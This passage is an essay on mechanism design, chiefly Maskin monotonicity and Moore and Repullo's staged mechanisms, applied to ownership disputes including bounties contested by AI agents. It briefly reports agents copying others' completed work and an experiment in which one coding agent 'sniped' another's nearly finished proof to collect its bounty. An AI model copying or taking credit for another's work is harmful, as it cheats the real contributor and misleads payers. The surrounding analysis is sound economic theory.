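# Subgame perfect implementation in ownership disputes, and whether it works when the claimants are AI agents

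## How to find the owner when only the claimants know

Subgame perfect implementation is a technique from economic theory for reaching the right decision when the parties know something the decision-maker does not. The decision-maker sets up a game with more than one move and chooses rules that lead players who think ahead to reveal what they know through their moves. John Moore and Rafael Repullo introduced the technique in 1988, building on work that Eric Maskin had circulated since 1977. Ownership disputes are a natural use for it because the claimants all know who the owner is, but the authority that must award the property does not.

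### A disputed bounty

An AI agent, A, does a piece of work that earns a bounty of 100. Another agent, B, copies A's evidence that the work is complete and claims the bounty too. Each claim costs 2 to file. If the money goes to B, A loses a further 5, perhaps because the record now credits B with A's work. If the payer destroys the bounty, A loses nothing beyond its fee. B doesn't care what happens to money it can't have. Leaving aside what the work cost A, which A has already spent, the agents end up with these amounts:

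| What happens to the bounty | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| It goes to A | 98 | −2 |
| It goes to B | −7 | 98 |
| The payer destroys it | −2 | −2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Gans and Holden (2022) proposed the structure in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* with a particular kind of theft in mind. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, anyone can see a claim for payment before it takes effect. In what traders call front-running, bots watch for such claims, resend them with their own address in place of the claimant's, and attach a higher fee so that their copy is processed first.

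AI agents that trade and collect payments are likely to run into the same trouble. An agent can copy a finished result with little effort and be paid before a person could look at the claim. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched a service through which agents pay each other at machine speed, sometimes in fractions of a cent, which is too small a sum to justify hiring an investigator. Payers who do check claims are struggling to keep up. Technology companies told Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, that a flood of poorly researched AI-written bug reports was making real flaws harder to spot. Payers also often can't see every agent that contributed. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, point out that a user whose agent relied on three others sees only the agent that answered. Suing the copier is difficult too. An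 agent cannot bear legal responsibility under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so the wronged party has to find a person or company behind it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, wrote that the identity and registration systems for doing so were missing. Mastercard's service does give every agent a credential, but this only identifies the claimant and doesn't show the payer who did the work.

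Something close to the bounty dispute has already happened in an experiment. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban had four coding agents compete for simulated bounties by proving theorems from a topology textbook. An agent could reserve a theorem by paying a tenth of its bounty, but could hold only ten reservations at once. An agent named Bob had used up its ten and was working on a theorem it had not reserved. When Bob's 3,716-line proof was almost complete, another agent, Alice, replaced it with a complete one and collected the bounty. The researchers list "proof sniping" among the failures that competition introduced. The case is less clear than that of A and B, because Alice did supply a finished proof. The researchers could see what had happened from the project's history, but a payer looking only at the final file could not have.

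In the First Book of Kings, two women claim the same living baby, and King Solomon orders his men to cut it in two. One woman begs him to give the child to her rival rather than kill it, the other tells him to go ahead, and Solomon awards the baby to the woman who begged. In *The economic wisdom of King Solomon* (Open Forum), Richard Holden calls this the first reported instance of implementation theory, the study of how to design games whose predicted outcome is desirable. Solomon's method would hardly work twice, though. The false claimant lost because she did not know how he would use her answer, and the next one would know to beg too.

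### What the ownership rule requires

In implementation theory, the designer is the authority that writes the rules, in this case the bounty's payer. The state is the fact that the claimants know and the designer does not. In the bounty dispute, the state is either that A did the work or that B did. (If B did it, the amounts in the table change places, and B loses 5 when the money goes to A.) A social choice function is a rule that assigns the right outcome to each state. The ownership rule is the social choice function that gives the object to its legitimate claimant, or owner. Any other claimant is a false claimant.

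The ownership rule gives the bounty to its owner, regardless of who needs it more or would pay more for it. If A is the owner, A gets the bounty even if A is rich and B is nearly out of funds. An auction would instead give the bounty to whoever bids more. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A would bid up to 105, with 100 for the money and 5 for keeping it away from B, while B would bid up to 100. A would win but pay 100 to receive 100, so it would earn nothing for its work. If B also had a private use for the credit worth 10, B would bid up to 110 and win.

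Blockchains that process claims in order of the fee attached come close to running such an auction unintentionally. Gans and Holden find that if both claimants pay the same fee and the order is random, A can expect only half the bounty, as if it were taxed at 50 percent. If the claimants can choose their fees, B will offer up to the full 100 to get ahead of A. An agent in A's position that foresees this will not do the work, however large the bounty.

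Economists who have tried to improve on Solomon's solution have also mostly used bids or auctions. Gans and Holden object that these solutions work only if the true mother would pay more for the baby than the other woman would. Nothing in the biblical story supports that assumption, and the other woman, who is distraught, may want the baby more.

An auction relies on cardinal information, which is how much an agent values each outcome. Ordinal information is only the order in which an agent ranks the outcomes. When A is the owner, A ranks its own payment first, destruction of the bounty second and payment to B last. B ranks its own payment first and is indifferent between the other two outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, a survey of the field, state that no game can implement a social choice function that picks different outcomes in two states unless some agent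 ranks some pair of outcomes differently in those states. A rule that depends on the intensity of preferences, such as giving the bounty to whoever would enjoy it most, fails this condition.

The limit is a problem for ownership because title is a fact about the past rather than a preference. If A did not mind B collecting the money, each agent would rank the outcomes the same way whoever had done the work, and no game could separate the owner from the copier. The loss of 5 is small next to the bounty, but it is the only part of the agents' preferences that depends on who did the work.

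A mechanism is a game in which the designer specifies the messages each claimant may send, the order in which they send them, and an outcome for every course of play. When the claimants all send their messages at once, the mechanism consists of a set of permitted messages *M<sub>i</sub>* for each claimant *i* and an outcome function *h*, which assigns an outcome *h(m)* to every combination *m* = (*m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m<sub>n</sub>*) of one message from each claimant.

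To predict what the claimants will do, the designer assumes complete information, meaning that every claimant knows the state, knows that the others know it, and so on. The first of these is easy to accept in the bounty dispute, since A knows that it did the work and B knows that it copied. Gans and Holden's approach also needs the owner to be among the claimants. If A's message never arrives, two copiers could contest a bounty that neither has a right to.

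### Reasoning from the last move

The basic prediction in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In the notation above, *m* is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can get an outcome it prefers to *h(m)* by changing only its own message.

In games with several moves this turns out to be too permissive. Take a game with two moves, and suppose that A has done the work and already filed its claim. B moves first, and either stays out or files a rival claim. If B files, A chooses between splitting the bounty equally and having the payer destroy it. The possible results are:

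- B stays out. A ends with 98 and B with 0.
- B files and A splits. B ends with 48, which is 50 less the fee. A ends with 43, which is 50 less the fee and less the 5 it loses when B collects.
- B files and A has the bounty destroyed. Both end with −2.

A wants B to expect destruction, because B would then stay out, preferring 0 to −2. If B stays out, A never has to carry out the threat, so planning to do so doesn't lower A's payoff and is a best response. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because once B has filed, A would choose a payoff of 43 over the −2 it would get from destruction.

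Backward induction exposes empty threats by starting at the end of the game. We work out what the last player would do at each point where it might have to move, replace that move with the resulting payoffs, and then do the same for the player before. Here A would split if B filed, so B chooses between 48 for filing and 0 for staying out, and files. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium because they are best responses at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The strategies in which A's threat keeps B from filing are not subgame perfect, because carrying out the threat is not A's best response once B has filed.

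Whether the threat is empty depends on how A ranks its options. If A's only alternative to destruction were to let B have the whole bounty, A would choose destruction, since −2 is better than −7. Gans and Holden rely on that ranking in their own mechanism, where the threat is to take the bounty from every claimant.

### Full and partial implementation

The simplest thing the payer could do is ask. Let A and B report at the same time who did the work. If the reports agree, the payer gives the bounty to the agent they name. If the reports disagree, the payer withholds the bounty and each agent pays a fine of 10. Suppose again that A did the work. The table gives A's result first and B's second:

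| | B reports "A did it" | B reports "B did it" |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports "A did it"** | 98, −2 | −12, −12 |
| **A reports "B did it"** | −12, −12 | −7, 98 |

If both agents tell the truth, A's payoff is 98 and B's is −2. If either agent alone changed its report, its payoff would fall to −12, so both telling the truth is a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose both agents report that B did the work, when in fact A did. B ends with 98 and has no reason to change its report. A ends with −7, but if A told the truth instead, the reports would disagree and A would end with −12. Agreeing on the lie is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction can't remove it, because the agents report simultaneously and nobody moves afterwards.

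A mechanism partially implements a social choice function if, in every state, at least one equilibrium gives the right outcome, and fully implements it if, in every state, every equilibrium does. With its fine of 10, the naive rule achieves only partial implementation, and it gives no reason to expect the honest equilibrium rather than the dishonest one. B might even be able to choose between them, because if B can convince A that B will name itself whatever A does, A's best response is to name B too.

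Adding more claimants would not solve this problem. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a version with three or more agents in which everyone reports the state and the designer ignores a single dissenter. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium without fines, because no agent can change the outcome by reporting something different. Unanimous lying is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. The designer can't use this version with two claimants, because when A and B disagree, the designer can't tell which of them is the dissenter.

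The lie is an equilibrium in the bounty dispute because the fine of 10 is larger than the 5 that A loses when B collects. If the fine were 3, A would end with −5 by contradicting B, which is better than −7, so A would do best to report the truth whatever B says. B can see this and would only lose another 3 by lying, so B would report the truth too, and the lie would no longer be an equilibrium. One round of reports can therefore be enough in some disputes, and Maskin monotonicity, a condition that Maskin found, helps determine which.

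The repair is delicate, however, because the payer has to be sure that its fine is smaller than A's loss. That requires cardinal information about A's preferences, which the payer can't observe. A tiny fine is the safer guess, but then B risks almost nothing by holding out. Even with a fine of 3, B does better to lie if it thinks there is more than about a 3 percent chance that A will give in.

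## Maskin monotonicity: when one round of reports can be enough

The lie failed with a fine of 3 because A would rather pay the fine and have the payer withhold the bounty than let B collect it. If B had done the work, A would have the opposite preference, since A loses nothing when the rightful owner collects and so would gain nothing by paying 3. A pair of outcomes that an agent ranks in opposite orders in two different states is called a preference reversal. The fine of 10 was too large to produce one, because A would rather let B collect than pay it, whoever did the work.

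Maskin found that a one-round mechanism always needs a reversal of this sort. The result comes from Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999).

### The condition and its proof

Write *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*, *θ*) for agent *i*'s payoff from outcome *a* in state *θ*, and *f*(*θ*) for the outcome that the social choice function *f* picks in that state. The function is Maskin monotonic if, for any two states *θ* and *θ′* in which it picks different outcomes, there is some agent *i* and some outcome *b* such that

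*u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*θ*), *θ*) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*b*, *θ*)  and  *u<sub>i</sub>*(*b*, *θ′*) > *u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*θ*), *θ′*).

Maskin monotonicity requires that if an outcome is right in state *θ* but not in state *θ′*, some agent likes it at least as much as some alternative *b* in *θ* but strictly prefers *b* in *θ′*. Equivalently, if an outcome is right in *θ*, and every agent who likes it at least as much as an alternative in *θ* still does in *θ′*, then it must be right in *θ′* too.

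Nash implementation requires Maskin monotonicity, as a short proof shows. Suppose a mechanism fully implements *f* in Nash equilibrium. In state *θ* it then has an equilibrium *m* with outcome *f*(*θ*), and no agent prefers to *f*(*θ*) any outcome it could bring about by changing its message alone. Now let the state change to *θ′*, and suppose no agent prefers an outcome to *f*(*θ*) that it did not already prefer in *θ*. Each agent can still reach only the same outcomes and still prefers none of them to *f*(*θ*), so *m* is also an equilibrium in *θ′*. Full implementation allows only right outcomes in equilibrium, so *f*(*θ*) must be right in *θ′*.

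This is what went wrong with the fine of 10: both agents naming B was an equilibrium whoever did the work.

### Three or more claimants

With at least three agents, monotonicity is almost enough by itself. Maskin's second result adds a condition called no veto power, which requires the rule to count an outcome as right if all agents but one rank it first or tied for first. Any rule that meets both conditions has a mechanism that fully implements it. Maskin stated this in the paper's 1977 version without a complete proof, according to Maskin and Sjostrom, and other economists supplied one in the 1980s.

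The proof builds the mechanism. Each of the *n* agents announces a state, an outcome, and a whole number from 1 to *n*. The designer then follows three rules:

1. If all the agents announce the same state, together with the outcome that is right in it, the designer carries out that outcome.
2. If exactly one agent dissents, the designer checks whether the dissenter would prefer the outcome it is asking for if the others were telling the truth. If it would, the designer ignores the dissent. If it would not, the designer grants the request.
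3. In all other cases the designer adds up the numbers, uses the total to select one agent, and carries out the outcome that this agent announced.

Suppose a third agent, C, has also copied A's evidence, and all three falsely announce that B did the work. A can dissent and ask for forfeiture, the outcome in which no claimant gets the object because the payer destroys it or gives it to a third party. If B had done the work, A would gain nothing from forfeiture, so the designer has no reason to suspect the request and grants it. A ends with −2 instead of −7 by dissenting, so the lie is not an equilibrium. The designer could not grant a request for the bounty in the same way, because a false claimant would want that too.

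When all the agents report the truth, none of them gains by dissenting, because a dissenter can obtain only outcomes that it likes no better than the right one. If they agree on a false report that would lead to a wrong outcome, monotonicity guarantees that some agent has a preference reversal it can exploit by dissenting.

In the remaining cases the agents disagree, and every agent except perhaps a lone dissenter can get its favourite outcome by announcing it and choosing a suitable number under the last rule. The disagreement can therefore be an equilibrium only if all those agents already have their favourite outcome, and any such outcome is correct under the no-veto-power condition. When three claimants each want the bounty for themselves, no two share a favourite, so the condition holds automatically.

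No veto power can fail if the third agent is a neutral witness. Someone who doesn't care who collects ranks every outcome joint first. So when B did the work, two of the three agents, A and the witness, still rank A's collecting first, and no veto power would make that the right outcome. One round of reports may still be enough, because no veto power is sufficient but not necessary. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a necessary and sufficient condition, which Moore and Repullo found in 1990, that doesn't assume it.

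Few people would want to run this mechanism. Its last rule works by leaving agents who disagree with no stable way to play. The basic version may also have bad equilibria in which agents choose their messages at random, although Maskin later fixed this. Maskin and Sjostrom say that such constructions are not meant to be realistic. The constructions show which rules a designer can hope to implement, and the designer then has to look for a simpler mechanism.

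### Why two claimants are harder

With two agents, there is no majority to dissent from. Suppose each agent sends the message it would send in equilibrium if it had done the work itself. The mechanism must assign some outcome to this pair of messages. If A did the work, B has deviated from equilibrium, so B must not prefer this outcome to A's collecting. If B did the work, A has deviated, so A must not prefer it to B's collecting. The designer can't tell which agent did the work, so the same outcome has to deter both from deviating.

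Jain, Korpela and Lombardi (2025), in *Two-player rationalizable implementation*, call this a punishment outcome. They also require that if the punishment is itself an equilibrium outcome in some state, it must be the right outcome there. They note that the two-agent problem disappears if some outcome is strictly worse than the right one for both agents in every state. For the bounty, forfeiture with a fine of 3 is such an outcome. It leaves each agent with −5, while an owner who collects has 98 and a false claimant who concedes has −2.

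With two agents, the designer also needs to know more about their preferences in advance. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, the agents might rank them in any strict order, and the designer wants a rule that never picks an outcome when both agents prefer another. Maskin and Sjostrom report that Nash equilibrium can implement such a rule only if it is dictatorial, meaning that the same agent always gets its favourite outcome. For each outcome, one of the agents must be able to bring it about whatever the other does, or the pair could be in equilibrium at an outcome they both like less. The same agent must have this power over every outcome, because otherwise the two could have different favourites, each be able to bring about its own, and have no equilibrium.

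A dictatorial rule would give the bounty to the same claimant whoever did the work, so the payer has to know something in advance about how claimants rank the outcomes. The payer can reasonably assume that each claimant wants the bounty. It is less obvious how claimants rank the outcomes in which they don't get it, and whether the ownership rule is Maskin monotonic depends on that ranking.

### The women before Solomon

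Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, writes out the preferences that the biblical story suggests, for two women named Ann and Beth. The true mother would rather see her rival raise the child than see it die. The impostor would rather see it die. Each cell lists the outcomes from best to worst:

| | Ann is the mother | Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
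| **Ann's ranking** | Ann gets the child; Beth gets the child; the child dies | Ann gets the child; the child dies; Beth gets the child |
| **Beth's ranking** | Beth gets the child; the child dies; Ann gets the child | Beth gets the child; Ann gets the child; the child dies |

If Ann is the mother, the right outcome is that Ann gets the child. If Beth is the mother instead, Ann still ranks that outcome first, and Beth, who ranks it last when Ann is the mother, now ranks it above the child's death. The outcome has not fallen in either woman's ranking, so monotonicity would require that Ann still get the child. The ownership rule gives the child to Beth, so it fails the condition.

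An impostor is more willing than a mother to protest when the other woman is awarded the child, which is the opposite of what Solomon needs. Suppose that Beth is the mother and both women have named Ann. To break up this lie, Solomon would have to offer Beth something for protesting. But an impostor in Beth's place would regard Ann's getting the child as the worst possible outcome, so she would protest in return for anything. Any offer that persuades a real mother to protest would therefore also tempt an impostor to overturn an honest verdict. Threatening to kill the child if the women disagree wouldn't deter an impostor either, since she prefers the child's death to losing.

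Much depends on whether the impostor is spiteful. Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, follows the story in assuming that the false mother acts from malice and wants the child only to deprive her rival of it. Solutions that use bids or auctions get a preference reversal by assuming that the true mother would pay a price for the child that the impostor would refuse.

Artemov uses delay to create one. Solomon hands over the child after a short delay, and a woman can object to a verdict for her rival by changing one of her reports, which halves the delay. Artemov assumes that a true mother who can't have the child wants it out of the king's custody as soon as possible, while the impostor would rather make her rival wait, so only the mother has a reason to object. Artemov concedes that the Bible doesn't describe the women's attitudes to delay. The mechanism also implements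 Solomon's rule only approximately, because the child always arrives slightly late.

A designer who wants to implement the rule exactly can also collect reports in stages. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that staged mechanisms can implement many rules that are not monotonic, often with only two agents.

### An owner who would rather nobody collected

Gans and Holden assume different preferences, which are also those of the bounty dispute:

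| | A did the work | B did the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A's ranking** | A collects; forfeiture; B collects | A collects; forfeiture and B's collecting tie |
| **B's ranking** | B collects; forfeiture and A's collecting tie | B collects; forfeiture; A collects |

When B did the work, the right outcome is that B collects, and A likes this as much as forfeiture. When A did the work, A strictly prefers forfeiture to B collecting. B collecting has fallen in A's ranking, so monotonicity does not require it to remain the right outcome. The same argument holds with A and B swapped, so the ownership rule satisfies monotonicity.

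The reversal is weak on one side, because A is indifferent when B is the owner and might carelessly force a forfeiture. A small fine, say 1, for forcing forfeiture removes the tie. If B did the work, A ends with −2 by letting B collect and −3 by forcing forfeiture. If A did the work, A ends with −7 by letting B collect and −3 by forcing forfeiture. A now strictly prefers to let B collect when B did the work and to force forfeiture when A did.

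With these preferences a very plain one-round mechanism is enough. Gans and Holden mention a version in which the payer burns the bounty whenever more than one agent claims it, and the filing fee takes the place of the fine. If A did the work and filing costs 2, the results are as follows, with A's first:

| | B claims | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims** | −2, −2 | 98, 0 |
| **A stays out** | −5, 98 | 0, 0 |

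A does better to claim, whatever B does. B can work this out and prefers 0 to −2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for A to claim and B to stay out. This requires the fee to be smaller than the 5 that A loses when B collects. If filing cost 6, an owner who expected B to claim would do better not to claim, and B could take the bounty unopposed.

Gans and Holden call this approach reasonable but prefer to add a second stage, partly because a false claimant who persists there has to pay another fee. Monotonicity still matters with stages, because Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, found that staged mechanisms can implement only monotonic rules if they must also work when the agents are slightly unsure of the state.

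The rule depends on the false claimant being indifferent between the bounty being forfeited and the other agent collecting it. A malicious false claimant would prefer forfeiture, so it would rank collecting the bounty itself first, forfeiture second and the other agent collecting it last. An owner ranks the outcomes the same way, so the two states give the same rankings and there is no longer a preference reversal.

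A fine can restore the difference between the owner and a malicious claimant only if malice is weaker than the owner's sense of loss. Suppose A is the owner and dislikes seeing B collect as much as losing 5, while B dislikes seeing A collect as much as losing 3. A would pay a fine of 4 to stop B, but B would not pay it to stop A. If the fine were 2, B would pay it too, and if it were 6, neither would. To set the fine, the payer would need to know both amounts, and this is the cardinal information that Gans and Holden set out to do without.

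### Claimants who care only about what they get

The last case needs no spite. Suppose each agent wants the bounty and is indifferent to everything that happens to it otherwise.

| | A did the work | B did the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A's ranking** | A collects; forfeiture and B's collecting tie | A collects; forfeiture and B's collecting tie |
| **B's ranking** | B collects; forfeiture and A's collecting tie | B collects; forfeiture and A's collecting tie |

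The two columns are identical. A's cost of doing the work makes no difference, since it lowers A's payoff by the same amount in every outcome. An AI agent whose training had taught it only to increase its own balance would have these preferences, unless a rival's payment somehow reduced what the agent could earn later.

The ownership rule fails Maskin monotonicity for these claimants because there is no preference reversal. Adding stages can help with Solomon's rule but not here, because no mechanism that relies on the agents' preferences over outcomes can fully implement the ownership rule for such claimants.

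To prove it, let each agent's payoff be

*u<sub>i</sub>* = *v<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* − *t<sub>i</sub>*,

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if agent *i* collects the bounty and 0 if it does not, *v<sub>i</sub>* is what the bounty is worth to it, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the total of its fees and fines. None of these payoffs depends on who did the work. Now take any mechanism, with one stage or many. The designer doesn't know the state, so the permitted moves, their order, and the outcome at the end of each course of play are the same in both states. The payoffs attached to those outcomes are the same too. The agents therefore face one and the same game whether A or B did the work.

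A strategy that is a best response in one state must then be a best response in the other, at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. So the two states have the same Nash equilibria and the same subgame perfect equilibria. If every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the bounty to A when A did the work, every one also gives it to A when B did the work, so the mechanism does not implement the ownership rule.

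The argument also holds with more than two claimants, and for any notion of equilibrium that depends only on the rules of the game and the players' payoffs. Larger fines don't help, because they are equally large in both states. Virtual implementation, which only requires the rule to be right with probability close to one, doesn't help either, because the same equilibrium can't almost always give the bounty to A and also almost always give it to B. Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, also point out that neither alternative helps when preferences over outcomes don't vary with the state.

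Partial implementation is still possible. If the payer asks both agents and fines them for disagreeing, honest reports are one equilibrium, but matching lies are another.

*Magical Implementation* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2024) studies two parties who claim a prize and whose preferences do not differ in any way a mechanism could use. It takes the impossibility of Nash implementation as obvious and turns to a method that relies on how people invent lies.

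The proof makes two assumptions that a payer could try to avoid. The first is that the agents can send the same messages whoever did the work, which is false if the owner can produce evidence that a copier can't. The second is that the agents have no preference for honesty in itself. Kartik and Tercieux show that in some settings even a very small preference for honesty is enough to change the result.

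## Moore and Repullo: asking in stages

A one-round mechanism needs a preference reversal that involves the outcome a false agreement would produce. Solomon's problem has no such reversal, but it has a different one. Ann would rather Beth had the child than see it die if Ann is the mother, but she has the opposite preference if she is the impostor. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed how a designer can use such a reversal by adding moves to the game.

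### A reversal elsewhere in the ranking

Suppose Ann and Beth are disputing a manuscript instead of a child, so that money can make up for its loss. They rank the outcomes as the women in the story do. Before any fines, the outcomes are worth these amounts to each woman:

| | If she is the owner | If she is the false claimant |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the manuscript | 100 | 100 |
| The other woman gets it | 60 | 0 |
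| It is destroyed | 40 | 20 |

The owner wants the manuscript to survive even if her rival gets it, while the false claimant is spiteful. An auction would give the manuscript to the wrong woman, because the false claimant would pay up to 100 to have it rather than let her rival have it, and the owner would pay only 40.

One round of reports can't work either, even with fines and rewards. As in Solomon's case, any offer that would persuade a cheated owner to protest would also tempt a false claimant. Paying the woman whom both have named to give up the manuscript fails too, because an owner would accept less than a false claimant, so any payment that would persuade a false claimant would also persuade an owner. The ownership rule is therefore not Maskin monotonic here.

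Moore and Repullo's approach leads to a game with three moves:

1. Ann names the owner. If she names Beth, Beth gets the manuscript and the game ends.
2. If Ann names herself, Beth agrees or challenges. If Beth agrees, Ann gets the manuscript and the game ends.
3. If Beth challenges, Ann pays a fine of 200 and chooses whether the manuscript goes to Beth or is destroyed. If Ann lets Beth have it, Beth also pays 200. If Ann has it destroyed, Beth receives Ann's 200.

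Suppose Ann is the owner. If Beth challenged her claim, Ann would end with −140 by letting Beth have the manuscript and −160 by having it destroyed, so she would let Beth have it. Beth would then end with −100, but she gets 0 by agreeing, so she agrees. Ann therefore names herself and gets 100, rather than the 60 she would get by naming Beth.

Now suppose Beth is the owner. After a challenge, Ann would have the manuscript destroyed, because that would leave her with −180 rather than the −200 she would get by letting Beth have it. Beth would therefore challenge, ending with 240 rather than the 60 she would get by agreeing. Ann can foresee this, so she names Beth, which leaves her with 0 rather than −180.

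The owner gets the manuscript in both states, and nobody pays anything. If play reaches the third move, Ann can't get the manuscript and owes the fine whatever she does, so she has no reason to pretend and her choice reveals the true state.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which a lie succeeds, but backward induction rules it out. If Beth is the owner, Ann can name herself and plan to let Beth have the manuscript after a challenge, in which case Beth would pay her fine of 200. Beth's best response to that plan is to agree. But the plan is an empty threat, because once Beth had challenged, a spiteful Ann would rather destroy the manuscript.

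### How far the method reaches

In the manuscript dispute, the reversal is one step removed from the right outcome. Moore and Repullo's general condition, which they call Condition C, allows any finite number of steps. Take two states *θ* and *θ′* and an outcome *a* that is right in *θ* but not in *θ′*. There must be a chain of outcomes *a* = *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*l*+1</sub>, and an agent *j<sub>k</sub>* for each link, such that

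*u<sub>j<sub>k</sub></sub>*(*a<sub>k</sub>*, *θ*) ≥ *u<sub>j<sub>k</sub></sub>*(*a*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *θ*)  for every *k* from 0 to *l*,

and

*u<sub>j<sub>l</sub></sub>*(*a*<sub>*l*+1</sub>, *θ′*) > *u<sub>j<sub>l</sub></sub>*(*a<sub>l</sub>*, *θ′*).

No agent gains by moving down the chain in state *θ*, but in state *θ′* the last agent reverses its ranking of the last two outcomes. If the chain has only one link, this condition is Maskin monotonicity.

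When Ann is the owner, the first outcome in the chain is that she gets the manuscript. In the second, Beth gets it and both women pay 200, which Beth likes less than the first. In the third, the manuscript is destroyed and Ann pays Beth 200. Ann's ranking of the second and third outcomes would be reversed if she were the false claimant.

Any staged mechanism that works must contain such a chain. If *a* is an equilibrium outcome in *θ* but not in *θ′*, some agent must want to deviate from that equilibrium in *θ′* but not in *θ*. Either that agent's ranking has changed, or its deviation now leads to a different outcome because a later player would act differently. In the second case, the same two explanations apply to the later player. The game has finitely many stages, so tracing the changes forward must eventually lead to an agent whose ranking has changed.

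Such a chain is necessary but not always sufficient. Moore and Repullo prove their positive result for what they call economic environments, which have at least one divisible private good, such as money, that every agent wants more of and that the designer can transfer between agents. With three or more agents, the designer can then implement almost any social choice function in at most three stages, provided that some agent's preferences differ between the states. This condition still excludes claimants who care only about what they get, because their preferences are the same whoever the owner is.

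With two agents, Moore and Repullo also require an outcome that is bad for both agents in every state, which the designer can impose when the agents' reports conflict. Taking money from both agents would work if the designer is free to throw it away.

The mechanism in the general proof is much less appealing than the one for the manuscript. With three or more agents, it opens much like Maskin's, with each agent announcing a state, an outcome and a whole number. The main difference is what happens when one agent dissents. If the dissenter is the agent at the first link of the relevant chain, play moves to a challenge stage, which is reached only when claims conflict, and the agents work their way along the chain. An agent that dissented truthfully gets to choose its favourite outcome, while one that dissented falsely can expect only the second outcome in the chain, which it likes no better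 than the first. Moore and Repullo describe such mechanisms as showing what is possible rather than what is realistic.

The simpler version, with one move at a time, relies on large fines. Money must be able to compensate each agent for any outcome, and there must be a limit to how much any outcome is worth. Any fine above 100 would be large enough for the manuscript, so the designer needs only an upper bound on the claimants' values. But a claimant who can't pay more than the manuscript is worth has less to fear from a challenge. With more than two agents, the mechanism needs only one other agent to know each agent's preferences, and the designer can give the fines to a third agent instead of keeping them. Moore and Repullo had contracts between firms in mind, but the version for a buyer and a seller has proved fragile when each party has small doubts about what the other knows.

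### Closing the gap between necessary and sufficient

Abreu and Sen (1990), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, came closer to an exact condition, which they call Condition α. It adds to Condition C that no agent in the chain may already have its favourite outcome in *θ′* at the point where it is supposed to depart. (It also restricts how the chain may end.)

The addition matters for Solomon, who could award the child or kill it but did not fine anyone. His problem satisfies Condition C. When Ann is the mother, the chain runs from her getting the child, to Beth getting it, to its death, and Ann is the agent at both links. The mother prefers the outcomes in that order, but if Ann is the impostor, she would rather the child die than go to Beth. However, an impostor who is about to get the child has no reason to take the first step in the chain.

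When Ann is the mother, Beth ranks Ann's getting the child last, so she would make any move that led to a different outcome. Ann can therefore get the child in equilibrium only if she has a strategy that secures it whatever Beth does. But she could use the same strategy as the impostor to get the child then too. Asking in stages would therefore not have been enough to solve Solomon's problem. He also needed fines or something else he could vary, such as the delay in Artemov's solution.

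Condition α is necessary for subgame perfect implementation and, with at least three agents, sufficient if the rule also satisfies no veto power. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for three or more agents. This condition replaces no veto power with unanimity, which requires only that the rule count an outcome as right if every agent ranks it first, and strengthens α slightly to limit what a single agent can veto. If the agents are never indifferent between two outcomes, α and unanimity are enough.

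One of Vartiainen's examples shows how long the chain can be. Three voters rank five options, and the Borda rule gives an option four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to zero. Two voters always rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*. The third ranks them *e*, *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* in one state and *b*, *c*, *e*, *a*, *d* in the other. Option *a* wins by nine points to eight in the first state, and *b* wins by ten to nine in the second. The rule is not monotonic, because *a* loses in the second state even though the third voter ranks it fourth, above only *d*, in both states. A staged mechanism can still implement the rule, using a chain that runs *a*, *d*, *e*, *b* and ends with the third voter's reversal between *e* and *b*. Abreu and Sen's sufficient condition doesn't cover this case, because two of the three voters rank *a* first even when *b* should win.

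If the payer of a bounty brings in a neutral witness, no veto power fails. Unanimity still holds, because the two claimants never have the same favourite outcome.

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, describe the problem of finding an exact condition for two agents as still open. Moore and Repullo found one for one-round mechanisms in *Nash Implementation* (1990). For staged mechanisms with two agents, Moore and Repullo have a sufficient condition that requires a bad outcome and rules out a shared favourite, but both requirements fail in the political disputes that Echenique and Núñez study. In Echenique and Núñez's own mechanism, one side proposes a set of policies. The other either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first side must choose. This fully implements a particular compromise between the two sides without payments.

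*Rational Bargaining* (2026) proves that no staged game can fully implement a certain bargaining rule for two agents. When two risk-neutral agents divide a dollar, the rule accepts any division that wastes nothing, including giving the whole dollar to either agent. Full implementation would need an equilibrium for each of those extremes, in which the agent who gets the dollar plays a strategy that holds the other to zero. If both agents play these strategies, both get nothing, an outcome the rule rejects, yet neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

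The ownership rule avoids this difficulty because it accepts only one outcome in each state. It also avoids a problem that *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) raises about Moore and Repullo's general mechanism, in which agents may fail to coordinate on one of several acceptable outcomes. A payer with two claimants doesn't need a general theorem, only a mechanism that works for its own dispute.

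### Making the second claimant pay

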